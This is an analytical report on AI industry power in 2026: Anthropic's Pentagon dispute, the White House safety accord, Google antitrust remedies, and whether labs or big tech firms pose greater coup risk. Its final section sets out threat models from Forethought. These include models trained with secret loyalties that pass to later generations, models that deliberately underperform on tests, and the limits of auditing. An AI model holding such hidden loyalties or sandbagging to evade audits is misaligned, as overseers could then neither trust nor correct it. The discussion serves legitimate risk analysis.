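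On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The petition was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

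Neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon made the other accept its terms. Anthropic kept its two bans but lost the Pentagon as a customer. The Pentagon avoided the bans by dropping Claude, and it never used the Defense Production Act. It had other developers to turn to, and OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the break.

It is less clear whether Anthropic's rivals won any limits of their own. OpenAI said its deal had safeguards, but Amodei dismissed them as "safety theater" in a leaked memo.

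A company that refuses the Pentagon could also lose business beyond its Pentagon contracts. The statute the appeals court applied covers work for the agency, so it does not stop a contractor from using Claude elsewhere in its business. Lawyers still advised contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, warns that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

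Anthropic survived this pressure easily. Its agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years, or about 0.15% of its annualised revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and that revenue was still growing very fast. The California court also struck down the broadest ban before the quarter ended. A smaller company with mostly government customers could not have held out in the same way.

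### What the White House accord requires

On September 29, 2026, four days after it lost in the appeals court, Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the same administration. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX also signed. The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

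The promises are voluntary. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight, with internal and external audits, and reports that the White House was considering whether to make them binding. Reuters reported on December 3 that the companies had until December 31 to set up safety teams and hire outside auditors. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

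*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up one of the terms as "police yourselves". That summary is fair for now, because each company hires its own auditor and the standards do not yet exist. The deadlines at least make it possible to check whether the companies have kept their promises.

Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, three of the four holders of the Pentagon's Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC) contracts, did not sign the accord. The public may learn more from it about how companies control their models than about how they run government clouds.

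### Whether company and state are fusing

Some critics say that large technology companies and the American state are becoming a single centre of power. This should mean that the two normally make important decisions as one body, that neither can leave, and that outsiders can't stop them. Close cooperation is not enough to show this, since armies have long bought weapons from private companies. Chinese companies come closer to it than American ones, because their leaders cannot openly defy the Communist Party on vital matters.

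| Sign of fusion | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Officials direct the company | The Pentagon's ultimatum; its "any lawful use" rule | Anthropic refused and stayed in business |
| Company leaders exercise state power | Musk's role in cutting federal agencies in 2025; Army commissions for technology executives | Musk left after a few months and fell out with the president |
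| Neither side can leave | SpaceX's launches; the cost of moving classified systems | Four companies hold JWCC, and three supply models to GenAI.mil |
| Nobody outside can intervene | Secret contracts; judges' deference on national security | Anthropic's win in California; the audits due under the accord |

The evidence is strongest for mutual dependence. SpaceX best meets this part of the standard, because the government found most of its contracts too important to cancel. The companies and the government also exchange personnel. In June 2025, for example, the Army made four current or former executives of Palantir, Meta and OpenAI part-time lieutenant colonels. But these officers advise the Army rather than command it, and Musk's quarrel with Trump showed how quickly a personal alliance can break.

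Open conflict between companies and the government is the best evidence that the two have not fused. Anthropic sued the government over military AI while the country was at war, and one judge ruled that officials had broken the law. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, although their employers stood to gain from its exclusion.

Having several vendors is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Pentagon can more easily replace any one company that refuses its demands. If every supplier has to accept the same "any lawful use" clause, adding a fourth or fifth gives the Pentagon more choice without adding another company that can refuse. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports a similar argument from Anthropic's request for a rehearing, that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

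The accord's audits are weak evidence too. Auditors may find that a company's controls are poor, but they check only the company, so a surveillance programme that officials have ordered could pass.

On this evidence, the United States has not reached fusion, although a few companies would find it very hard to abandon the government, and the government would find it very hard to abandon some of them. A secret order that forced a developer to remove its limits, and that no court could review, would be much stronger evidence of fusion than anything in the public record so far.

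## The United States cases against Google and the limits of court-ordered separation

The American government buys Gemini for the Pentagon, but it has also spent six years suing Google under competition law. It won a case about search in 2024 and another about advertising technology in 2025. In both cases it asked the judge to order Google to sell part of the company, which is called a structural remedy. Both judges refused and chose conduct remedies, which restrict what Google may do without breaking it up.

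### The search case

The Justice Department and 11 states sued Google in October 2020, and dozens more states followed. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements that appear with search results.

Google's offence lay in contracts that paid Apple, Samsung, phone networks and browser developers to make its search engine the default. These payments came to more than $26 billion in 2021. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) recounts that half of American searches went through defaults under these contracts. Another 20% went through copies of Chrome that people had installed themselves, which left rivals about 30% to compete for. Rivals also missed out on data about which results people click, which search engines use to improve. Google's share of searches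 rose from 80% in 2009 to 89% in 2020.

The government wanted Google to sell Chrome at once, and to sell Android if competition had not improved after five years. It also asked the court to ban nearly all payments for default placement, bar Google from favouring its own products, and make Google share data with rivals. Google offered to give up exclusive contracts for three years.

In November 2024, an earlier version of the government's plan asked the court to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. Truth on the Market's *Avoiding Misguided Remedies in the Google Search Antitrust Case* (2025) criticized restrictions on Google's AI ventures, among other proposals, as going too far. Anthropic objected that a forced sale would make it harder to raise money. In March 2025 the government dropped the demand, telling the court that it might have unintended consequences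 in a fast-changing field. It asked instead for advance notice of Google's future AI investments, and Mehta refused that too. The forced sale was the only proposal in either case that would have cut a tie between Google and a rival model developer.

Mehta announced his decision on remedies in September 2025. He called the sale of Chrome a poor fit, partly because Google had not used Chrome to impose the illegal contracts. The sale would also have left the monopoly in place. The government's economist, Tasneem Chipty, estimated that it would move about 7% of the market to rivals, leaving Google with about 82%. That share alone would contribute more than 6,700 points to the HHI, over three times the threshold for a highly concentrated market. On Android, the government had offered no evidence that a sale was feasible.

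The arguments over the payment ban were more evenly balanced. Mehta accepted that a ban might open up the market, but he expected most phone and browser companies to keep Google as the default anyway because it was the best search engine. Google would then have had the same searches for free. Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, feared that losing the payments could put it out of business. Mehta allowed the payments to continue but said he would reconsider if competition did not return.

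### How AI widened the order and weakened it

The first witness at the remedies hearing in April 2025 described generative AI as a near-term threat to search engines, which no witness had done at the 2023 trial. Much of the hearing was about whether Google could extend its dominance in search to AI.

Google argued that chatbots did not belong in a case about search. Mehta applied a test from the remedies stage of the Microsoft case of the early 2000s, under which a court may protect a new technology if it can do a similar job to the products the monopolist shut out and has a reasonable chance of weakening the monopoly. Chatbots passed because, like search engines, they answer questions on almost any subject. Apple's Eddy Cue testified that established search companies could not compete with Google to be the default search engine in Safari, but newer ones such as OpenAI and Perplexity might.

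Because of AI, Judge Mehta extended the order to Gemini and made chatbot developers eligible for Google's data. But AI was also a reason for him to be lenient. Investors were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI companies, so he thought Google might no longer be able to outbid everyone for default placement.

The court's *Final Judgment* (2025), issued on December 5, took effect 60 days later and lasts six years. It has three main parts:

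- **Default deals.** Google may not make a phone manufacturer install Gemini in order to get the Play store, or pay it to leave out a rival's assistant. It may still pay for placement, but each contract must end within a year.
- **Data.** Google must sell rivals certain search data at cost. This includes a list of the web pages in its index and some of the data on users' searches that it uses to rank results. It does not have to share its ranking methods or its trained language models.
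- **Search results.** Rivals can also buy Google's search results and advertisements for their own users. In the first year they may use Google's results for up to 40% of their American queries, and the limit then falls over five years.

The third part matters for chatbots, which often look up current information before they answer. Nick Turley, an OpenAI executive, testified in 2025 that Google had turned down OpenAI's request for access to its search results. This is an actual example of a company refusing to supply a rival in the next layer, and the judgment gives the rival a way around that refusal.

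To qualify, a company must protect the data, plan to compete with Google in search or search advertising, and pose no risk to American national security. It must show this again every year. A second *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), published with the judgment, explains that Google had warned that companies might sign up for the data and then abandon their plans to compete.

The same opinion narrows the definition of an AI product to one whose main functions include answering questions on a wide range of topics. This covers the Gemini app but not the AI features in Google Photos or Gmail. Under the judgment, Google can still build Gemini into its own products, including by putting it in Chrome and above its search results, because Mehta found no legal or factual basis for a rule against Google favouring its own services.

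It is less clear whether the one-year limit applies to the Siri agreement. The judgment counts preferential licensing terms as payment, so the limit could apply if Google sold Apple its model technology cheaply on condition that Gemini got a particular place on the iPhone. The published terms contain no such condition.

### Appeals and the dispute over implementation

Both sides have appealed. Google wants the appeals court in Washington to overturn the finding that it broke the law, arguing that competition on the merits is never illegal, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). The government defends the finding but wants to end Google's revenue-sharing payments to Apple and others, as MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports. The states also want the payments banned, arguing that Google otherwise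 remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*.

The two sides jointly asked the court to hear the appeals as early as December 9, 2026 (Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). Even if the court hears them that day, it will probably not rule until 2027.

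In October 2026 Google told Mehta that the Justice Department and the states were demanding measures that went beyond his order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. Some such dispute was likely, because the judgment put off deciding how often Google must release user data, how to protect users' privacy and how quickly the 40% limit should fall. A five-person technical committee, which Google pays for, advises on these questions and can inspect Google's source code. Google has good reason to argue over each detail, since the judgment lasts only six years and delay uses up part of that time.

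### Advertising technology

The second case concerns advertisements on other companies' websites. When someone opens a news article, a program called an ad server chooses which ad to show in each space. It often gets offers from an exchange, which runs an auction among advertisers while the page loads. Google owns a leading ad server for publishers, DFP, and a leading exchange, AdX.

The Justice Department and eight states sued in January 2023. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had illegally monopolised both markets and tied the two products. Publishers needed AdX to reach many advertisers, and Google gave them full access to it only if they also used DFP. *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* (Vaheesan, 2026) notes that Brinkema repeatedly called this "coercive". It is close to the case Whinston modelled, in which a monopolist takes sales from rivals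 in a second market by tying its product there to one that customers need.

The government asked Judge Brinkema to make Google sell AdX and publish the code DFP uses to pick the winning advertisement. If those steps were not enough, Google would also have to sell the rest of DFP. She rejected all three proposals in a two-page order on September 2, 2026, according to PPC Land's *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies* (2026).

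The judge accepted most of the conduct remedies the two sides had proposed. PPC Land's *Judge spares Google's ad exchange and rewrites its auction rules instead* (2026) describes the result as new rules for the auction under the same owner. Google's proposals included passing AdX's live bids to rival ad servers and letting publishers set different minimum prices for different bidders. If the rules work, a publisher will be able to leave DFP without losing the advertisers on AdX.

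Brinkema's full opinion became public two weeks later. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* reports that observers thought it showed the legal and practical difficulties of breaking up a technology company. Brinkema had raised one of these difficulties, time, at closing arguments in November 2025, when she said that a sale would be harder to enforce during an appeal than rules on conduct. The Justice Department praised the remedies but did not rule out appealing her refusal to order a sale, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*.

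Private lawsuits may cost Google more than the government's case. Publishers including the Daily Mail are seeking damages in New York and have asked the judge not to delay their trial while Google appeals (Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*). Damages would not, however, change which layers Google owns.

### Epic and the Play store

Epic Games, the developer of Fortnite, won a private jury case over Google's app store, Play, in December 2023. The trial judge ordered Google to let rival stores offer Play's catalogue of apps and to distribute those stores through Play. An appeals court upheld the order in July 2025. It reasoned that banning Google's illegal conduct would not be enough, because Play had become entrenched by attracting both developers and users. In November 2025 Epic and Google proposed replacing parts of the order with lower fees and an easier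 way to install approved rival stores. A second store would give a company such as Anthropic another way to reach Android users if Google ever removed Claude from Play.

### Why American courts rarely separate a company

The appeals court that oversees Mehta requires the government to show a clear and significant causal link between the illegal conduct and the monopoly before a judge can order a sale. ITIF's *Breakdown Not Breakup* (2025) approves of Mehta's requirement of stronger evidence for more severe remedies. He found that the contracts had helped Google keep its monopoly, but so had a better search engine and years of investment. After two trials he could not attribute enough of Google's dominance to the contracts to justify a sale.

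The link between the product and the violation was much closer in the advertising case. The Department of Justice told Brinkema that Chrome had been neither a monopoly nor part of the illegal conduct, whereas Google had illegally built monopolies in AdX and DFP and used both products to break the law. It also warned that conduct remedies would require Google to act against its own financial interests for years, under permanent court supervision. Brinkema still refused to order a sale. A close link therefore does not guarantee a sale, and a link would be harder to establish for Google's chips or data centres, which played no part in either violation.

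A company also becomes harder to split when it integrates its layers tightly, whether or not it intended this. Chrome depends on Google's data centres, security systems and sign-in service, and on internal software that no other company can use. A computer scientist who testified for Google said that recreating all this would be hard, "if not impossible". Mehta thought a separate Chrome would probably be a worse product. Google could make the same argument about Gemini, which it trains and runs on its own chips.

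**Market definition.** Each case applies only to the markets in which the government proved a monopoly. In the search case these were American markets, but more than 80% of Chrome's users live outside the United States, which was another reason not to order Chrome's sale. The government would need a new case about an AI market to reach Google's AI business directly. American courts rarely find monopoly power when a company has less than half of a market. Google has about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, and Gemini gets about 22% of chatbot visits. This part of American law does not combine a company's positions in different layers, and a company can be strong in every layer without having a monopoly in any of them.

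American companies are also usually free to refuse to deal with a rival. Mehta relied on this principle in 2024 when he rejected a claim that Google had to give Microsoft equal treatment in one of its advertising tools. Google could probably lawfully refuse to rent more TPUs to Anthropic, unless the refusal broke a contract or was part of a wider scheme to keep a monopoly.

A merger is easier to challenge than a monopoly, because the government only has to show that the merger may substantially lessen competition. Mehta called a sale the natural remedy for an illegal acquisition. But Google designed its TPUs and built Chrome itself, and it bought Android in 2005 and the laboratory DeepMind in 2014.

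The search case took more than five years from complaint to final judgment, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in the middle of that period. At the recent rate of growth, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter would rise about a hundredfold in five years. The advertising case took three years and eight months, but Digiday's *Pragmatism, not idealism, will determine the fate of Google’s ad tech empire* (2025) estimated that a full appeal could take another 18 to 30 months. Counted from Brinkema's order, an appeal of that length would end in 2028 or early 2029.

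Delay can also change the outcome of a case. The FTC sued in 2020 to make Meta sell Instagram and WhatsApp. It lost in November 2025 because the judge found that Meta by then competed with TikTok and YouTube and no longer had a monopoly. Law360 counts this case and the two Google cases as three failed attempts by American authorities to break up a large technology company. Trials against Amazon and Apple are still to come.

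### Europe's duties to open Android and search

The European Union can make Google open its products without first proving a new violation. Its Digital Markets Act places duties on "gatekeepers", companies that control important routes between businesses and users. Google has had to comply since March 2024. In July 2026 the European Commission issued two binding decisions that set out what some of these duties mean for AI (European Commission, *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android*, 2026).

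The first concerns Android, which about 60% of EU users have on their phones. Users must be able to start a rival assistant by voice, as they can with Google's, and let it carry out tasks in other apps, such as booking a taxi. According to BTW Media, rivals will also be able to use the AI models that run on the device. Most of the changes must be part of Android 18 by August 1, 2027.

The final decision gives Google more discretion than the draft did. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) reports that five of the features are open only to developers that pass a certification scheme run by Google. Some control makes sense, for the same security reasons that Apple gives. But it lets Google decide which of Gemini's competitors can use these features, and a slow or fussy process could hold them back even if Google never refuses them outright.

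The second decision requires Google to share anonymised data about searches and clicks with other search engines, including chatbots that search the web. Google had until November 2026 to finalise the data and must start sharing it in January 2027. Before sharing with a company, Google can check whether doing so would create serious security or privacy risks. The Commission also set a pricing formula because it considered Google's earlier offer ineffective.

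| | American search judgment | European decisions |
|---|---|---|
| What the authority had to prove | An illegally maintained monopoly | That Google is a gatekeeper for the service |
| Gemini on Android | Manufacturers may install rivals; Google may still pay for placement | Rivals get access to many of the functions Gemini uses |
| Search data | For search engines and chatbots, at cost | For search engines and chatbots with search, at a formula price |
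| Duration | Six years | No fixed end |

The European approach deals better with the practical disadvantages that rival assistants face. A manufacturer's freedom to install ChatGPT matters little if ChatGPT can't do what Gemini does on the same phone. The American judgment limits the contracts that determine which assistant most people see first. The two approaches would work best together, but each applies only in its own territory.

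Bruegel (2026), a Brussels research institute, argues that Europe's measures could stop Google from monopolising AI services as it monopolised search, and that preventing market power is far better than trying to undo it. The history of the search case supports this. But the European route is also slow, as Android users will see the changes more than three years after Google's duties began. Google can still challenge the decisions in court. A company can also respond by withholding a product, as Apple did when it kept Siri AI off iPhones in the EU.

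In a separate case about advertising technology, the European Commission ordered Google in 2025 to stop favouring its own ad exchange and asked for a plan to end its conflicts of interest. Digiday's *Google, the ‘Teflon monopolist,’ braces for even more challenges* reports that the Commission could impose its own remedies, possibly including a sale, if that plan was inadequate.

### Which layers the orders reach

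| Remedy | Layer it touches | What Google keeps |
|---|---|---|
| One-year, non-exclusive default deals (US) | Distribution, on other companies' phones and browsers | Chrome, Android and the right to pay |
| Search data for rivals (US and EU) | Models and applications, through data they can use | Its ranking methods and trained models |
| Search results and advertisements for rivals (US) | Models and applications, through results they can look up | Its search engine, and less competition from rivals' own if they come to rely on it |
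| Disclosure of changes to search ad auctions (US) | None directly; search advertising pays for much of the stack | Control of the auctions |
| New rules for AdX and DFP (US) | None directly; a smaller source of advertising money | Both products |
| Rival app stores (US, Epic) | Distribution, through the app store | The Play store |
| Access to Android functions (EU) | Distribution, and models that run on the phone | Android, and certification for five features |
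| Technical committee (US) | None; it monitors the search remedies | n/a |

The remedies mostly concern distribution and search data. No order covers Google Cloud, the design or sale of TPUs, the training of Gemini or Google's investment in Anthropic. Google can still decide which rivals get its newest chips and how much advertising profit to spend on Gemini. Search data can help a rival answer questions, but not if the rival can't get enough computing power.

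Even if the government won both appeals, it would still have no remedy for the chip and cloud layers. This is partly a matter of timing, since the cases began as complaints about search, advertising and apps. The judges also had no authority to redesign Google's whole business.

### Whether Google's advantages survive

Vaheesan argues that both judges recognised Google's methods as illegal but let the company keep the means to use them. He has little concern about Apple, Samsung and Verizon losing Google's payments, since all three are rich. Public Knowledge's *Google Search Remedies* had recommended that Google sell both Chrome and Android and stop all default deals.

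Their case is strongest on payments, where Mehta conceded much of it. He wrote that Google can afford to pay more than its rivals, which gives distributors a reason to stay with it, and that this could weaken his other remedies. A one-year contract lets a rival bid more often but doesn't give it more money to bid with. Vaheesan's point about rich companies is weaker because it leaves out Mozilla, which is not rich and whose browser competes with Chrome.

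Hovenkamp and Melamed (2025), in *Appraising the Google Search Antitrust Remedies*, think Mehta was right not to break up Google, but find inconsistencies in how he dealt with the default agreements. Reason Foundation's *Google avoids court-ordered breakup as AI revitalizes competition* goes further, crediting AI with reviving competition. OpenAI had built the most popular chatbot without a phone, a browser or a search engine, and Anthropic was growing very fast. Companies like these might no longer have needed a judge to weaken Google in 2025.

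The evidence for that view was mixed even then. Mehta found that AI had improved search but had not yet changed which company led the market. Microsoft had added AI to its search engine, Bing, and believed it had closed the quality gap with Google, at least on desktop computers. Still, no new distributor had made Bing its default. Since then, Google's search volume has kept growing, and Gemini has gained on ChatGPT. AI companies now compete seriously with Google to answer people's questions, but Google still has its search business and can still pay for defaults.

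Better evidence should come by early 2027, when the first one-year contracts expire and Apple and Samsung have to choose again. If they pick other assistants despite Google's offer to pay, Mehta's confidence in AI competition will look justified. If both renew, the reason could be that Gemini is better or that Google pays more, and he will have to work out which before he reconsiders the ban.

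## Whether large technology companies or specialised AI labs pose the greater risk

The court orders against Google do not affect most of its stack, and none of them restricts OpenAI or Anthropic. How much that matters depends on how a company might turn AI into political power. A developer with a much better model than its rivals could try to do so suddenly, while a company that provides cloud computing, phones and office software could do so gradually, as others come to depend on it.

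Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives the most detailed account of the sudden route. They argue that one person or a small group could use AI to seize control of a state, even an established democracy. Coups have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, many of whom might refuse. AI that outperforms top human experts could remove that need in three ways.

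### Loyal workforces, secret loyalties and exclusive access

An institution could replace its staff with AI systems that obey its leader. In one of Forethought's examples, a company builds an AI to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want it to refuse unethical requests too, but managers object that this would make it less productive. The finished system will then carry out legal instructions that help someone prepare a coup. Similarly, a president could insist that autonomous weapons obey presidential orders, and the military, rushing to deploy them, might not decide what they should do if an order is illegal.

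To build a loyal AI workforce, a company needs AI that can do its employees' jobs and a leader whom nobody can overrule. The frontier developers are closest to having the AI. Elon Musk at SpaceX and Mark Zuckerberg at Meta have the firmest control over their companies. A company that sells a loyal workforce to an army also needs military contracts, and that workforce would more likely obey a president than the company's chief executive.

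Forethought wants military AI to refuse some orders even when a commander insists they are legal. American policy has moved in the opposite direction, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed. Commanders have good reason to dislike unpredictable refusals, but someone planning a coup would also want AI that never refuses.

A chief executive could also tell the company's internal AI to build a secret loyalty into the next generation of models, which could pass it on until later models run weapons or government offices. This would require control over training and very few people watching it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX all train frontier models, so any of them might manage it. Amazon and Microsoft are less well placed, because other companies train the best-known models they sell.

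Researchers have trained models with hidden objectives, though 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* calls these objectives basic and easy to detect. Auditors can test a model in many situations, study its internal workings or search its training data for signs of tampering. But a company may not give them enough access, and their own AI may be weaker than the model they are checking. Users noticed the unapproved changes to Grok's instructions because they were crude, but a preference spread through billions of trained parameters would be harder to find.

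A few people could also keep the most dangerous capabilities for themselves, such as designing weapons, breaking into computers or planning a political campaign. They would need a leading model, enough chips to run many copies of it, and access without the usual safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google best meet these requirements. Developers already use new models internally for months before releasing them. Forethought expects them to limit their own employees' access as models become more dangerous, but executives could exempt themselves from those limits.

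A few months' head start matters more when progress is fast. Suppose one developer is three months ahead of its closest rival. If AI capability, on some agreed scale, doubles every year, the leader's model is about 1.2 times as capable as the rival's. If AI takes over AI research and capability doubles every month, the leader's model is eight times as capable.

Someone with such an advantage might not need to control a whole army. 80,000 Hours notes that 60 soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967 and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Both coups succeeded because other units did not intervene. AI might help a small group confuse or intimidate the people who could stop it.

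Forethought's April 2025 paper "AI-Enabled Coups" said that all three dangers would require AI far more capable than the systems of the time. AI has improved greatly since, but no country is known to have replaced its soldiers with machines that could carry out a coup alone. Exclusive access is the most immediate of the three dangers because it does not require an army or a government to adopt the AI first.

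### The case that labs are more dangerous

The strongest reason to worry about the labs is that they are trying to automate AI research. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets this as Anthropic's core business plan and notes that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. 80,000 Hours warns that the first developer to succeed could enter a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up further improvements to AI. Google is pursuing the same goal, but it also has many other businesses.

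The labs also have leading models. Forethought found that, as of April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever topped the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. The same three were ahead in November 2026, when the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Neon third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis had ranked another Google model first three weeks earlier.

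A developer that loses its lead within weeks doesn't hold it long enough to overthrow anyone. But public rankings cover only the models that testers can access, and a developer planning to misuse its best model would have strong reason to hide it. Forethought points out that a model secretly loyal to its developer's executives could also deliberately underperform on tests.

Leadership at the labs is also concentrated. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the seven founders own a company that holds a single special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters but no claim on profits. A separate trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects a majority of the directors.

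The trust makes the founders easier to restrain than Musk, whom SpaceX's board cannot remove. But Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Outside investors therefore cannot stop the founders, and the trustees can stop them only if enough employees support the trustees or stay neutral.

### The case that large companies are more dangerous

OpenAI probably used slightly more computing power than Google DeepMind at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The estimates below, in H100-equivalents, cover research, training and answering users' requests.

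| Developer | Median estimate | 90% interval | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Rented, largely from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Rented, largely from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
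| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX |

The intervals for OpenAI and DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been ahead. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that developers rarely disclose their chips, so the estimates rely on electricity use, spending and similar clues. The estimates are least reliable for Google and Meta, which divide their chips between frontier AI and other work.

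These figures understate Google's strength, because Google owned a little over 5 million H100-equivalents at the time and DeepMind used less than a third of them. If Google's leaders gave DeepMind all of them, DeepMind would have about three times as many as OpenAI. Anthropic was using some of those chips, so this would also weaken a rival. A specialised lab has no such reserve and would have to persuade a cloud company to supply more chips.

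Moving chips to AI research would seriously harm Google's business, since the company would have to break contracts and take chips away from Search and YouTube. Customers would notice at once, so it would be a poor way to start a secret project. But it could make a large difference in an open race, especially if AI research requires many experiments.

The labs' share of AI computing power has been growing. OpenAI's computing power rose about seventeenfold in two years. In May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's operating AI chips. If their share started at 20% and grew by a third each year, it would reach around 80% within five years. They would probably rent those chips from the same few owners.

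The use of chips also changes faster than their ownership. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which has roughly 300,000 H100-equivalents. That is about a quarter of what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025 and half of what SpaceXAI was using. The table is therefore a poor guide to the two companies' current positions.

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 50% more than in the previous quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Anthropic's was $17 billion. Their combined revenue was less than Google Cloud's and about a fifth of Alphabet's.

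Alphabet can also fund AI from advertising, while the labs depend on investors and on customers who may leave. OpenAI is still far from profitable, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, then an operating loss of $567 million in the third after spending $5 billion on short-term computing (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Its computing commitments have reached $895.4 billion, about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

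Large companies also put AI in search results and office software, where it reaches people who never chose to use it. Several run government systems that would take years to replace. Some have a controlling founder, so they combine the labs' concentrated leadership with far greater resources.

The comparison is most one-sided for Google because it owns a frontier lab, DeepMind. Google has most of what makes OpenAI dangerous and much that OpenAI lacks. Amazon better shows how much risk size adds by itself. It has chips, data centres and government contracts, but it would need either Anthropic's or OpenAI's cooperation to misuse their models or much better models of its own.

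### What could restrain each kind of company

| Restraint | Large technology companies | Specialised labs |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators | Competition orders and European duties, mainly on distribution | Few duties of that kind; OpenAI and Anthropic have promised outside audits under the White House accord |
| Shareholders | Can win votes at Microsoft and Amazon, but not against the founders of Meta, Alphabet or SpaceX | Cannot outvote Anthropic's founders or replace the board of OpenAI |
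| Staff | Many people who might object, though few work on frontier models | Scarce researchers whom rivals would gladly hire |
| Customers | Slow to leave a cloud or change a default | Often free to cut spending at short notice |
| Suppliers | Could stop new chips, with a delay | Could withdraw computing power, sometimes at once |

The clearest difference is in how much each depends on suppliers. A lab that rents chips needs its cloud providers to keep serving it, and an alarmed provider could switch off the lab's machines during an attempted coup. Nobody outside Google could switch off TPUs in Google's own buildings. But a provider can only intervene if it knows what is happening, and a lab can limit the effect of one provider's shutdown by spreading its work across several clouds.

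Staff can be powerful enough to overrule a company's board, but they do not always use that power to restrain the person in charge. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board reinstated him. Altman was back within five days.

Forethought expects this restraint to weaken everywhere as AI replaces researchers. It may weaken first at specialised labs if they automate AI research first. A company loses less if an engineer who has not written code for months resigns, and that engineer may not know what the company's newest model can do.

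Regulators know much more about the large companies than about specialised labs, but the cases against Google concerned search and advertising. An audit of a lab's models would be more relevant to secret loyalties, provided the auditors get full access and do not rely on the lab's own AI. The accord does not yet guarantee either condition.

### Labs that are becoming large technology companies

OpenAI already has a consumer business on the scale of the largest platforms. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in November that it had 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million subscribers (杨, 2026, *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元*). Business customers now bring in half of its revenue. Friar also described the old Azure contract as a constraint and expects sales through other clouds to help OpenAI considerably in 2027.

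OpenAI is moving into hardware too. In January 2025 it announced Stargate, a plan with SoftBank, Oracle and others to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres. In May it agreed to buy io, a device company founded by the former Apple designer Jony Ive, for about $6.5 billion in shares. In October it said Broadcom would help it deploy 10 gigawatts of chips designed by OpenAI, with the last due by the end of 2029. For comparison, all the computing OpenAI used at the end of 2025 drew 1.9 gigawatts.

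If all of this works, OpenAI will be a full-stack company with a phone-like device as its own route to users. It is still a long way from that, because it rents the computing at Stargate's first site from Oracle, relies on TSMC to make its chips like everyone else, and would have to sell a device to people who already own a phone.

Anthropic has gone less far, because its largest TPU arrangements are leases and cloud contracts. In November 2025 it announced a $50 billion plan for the cloud company Fluidstack to build it data centres in Texas and New York. It has no device, browser or operating system of its own.

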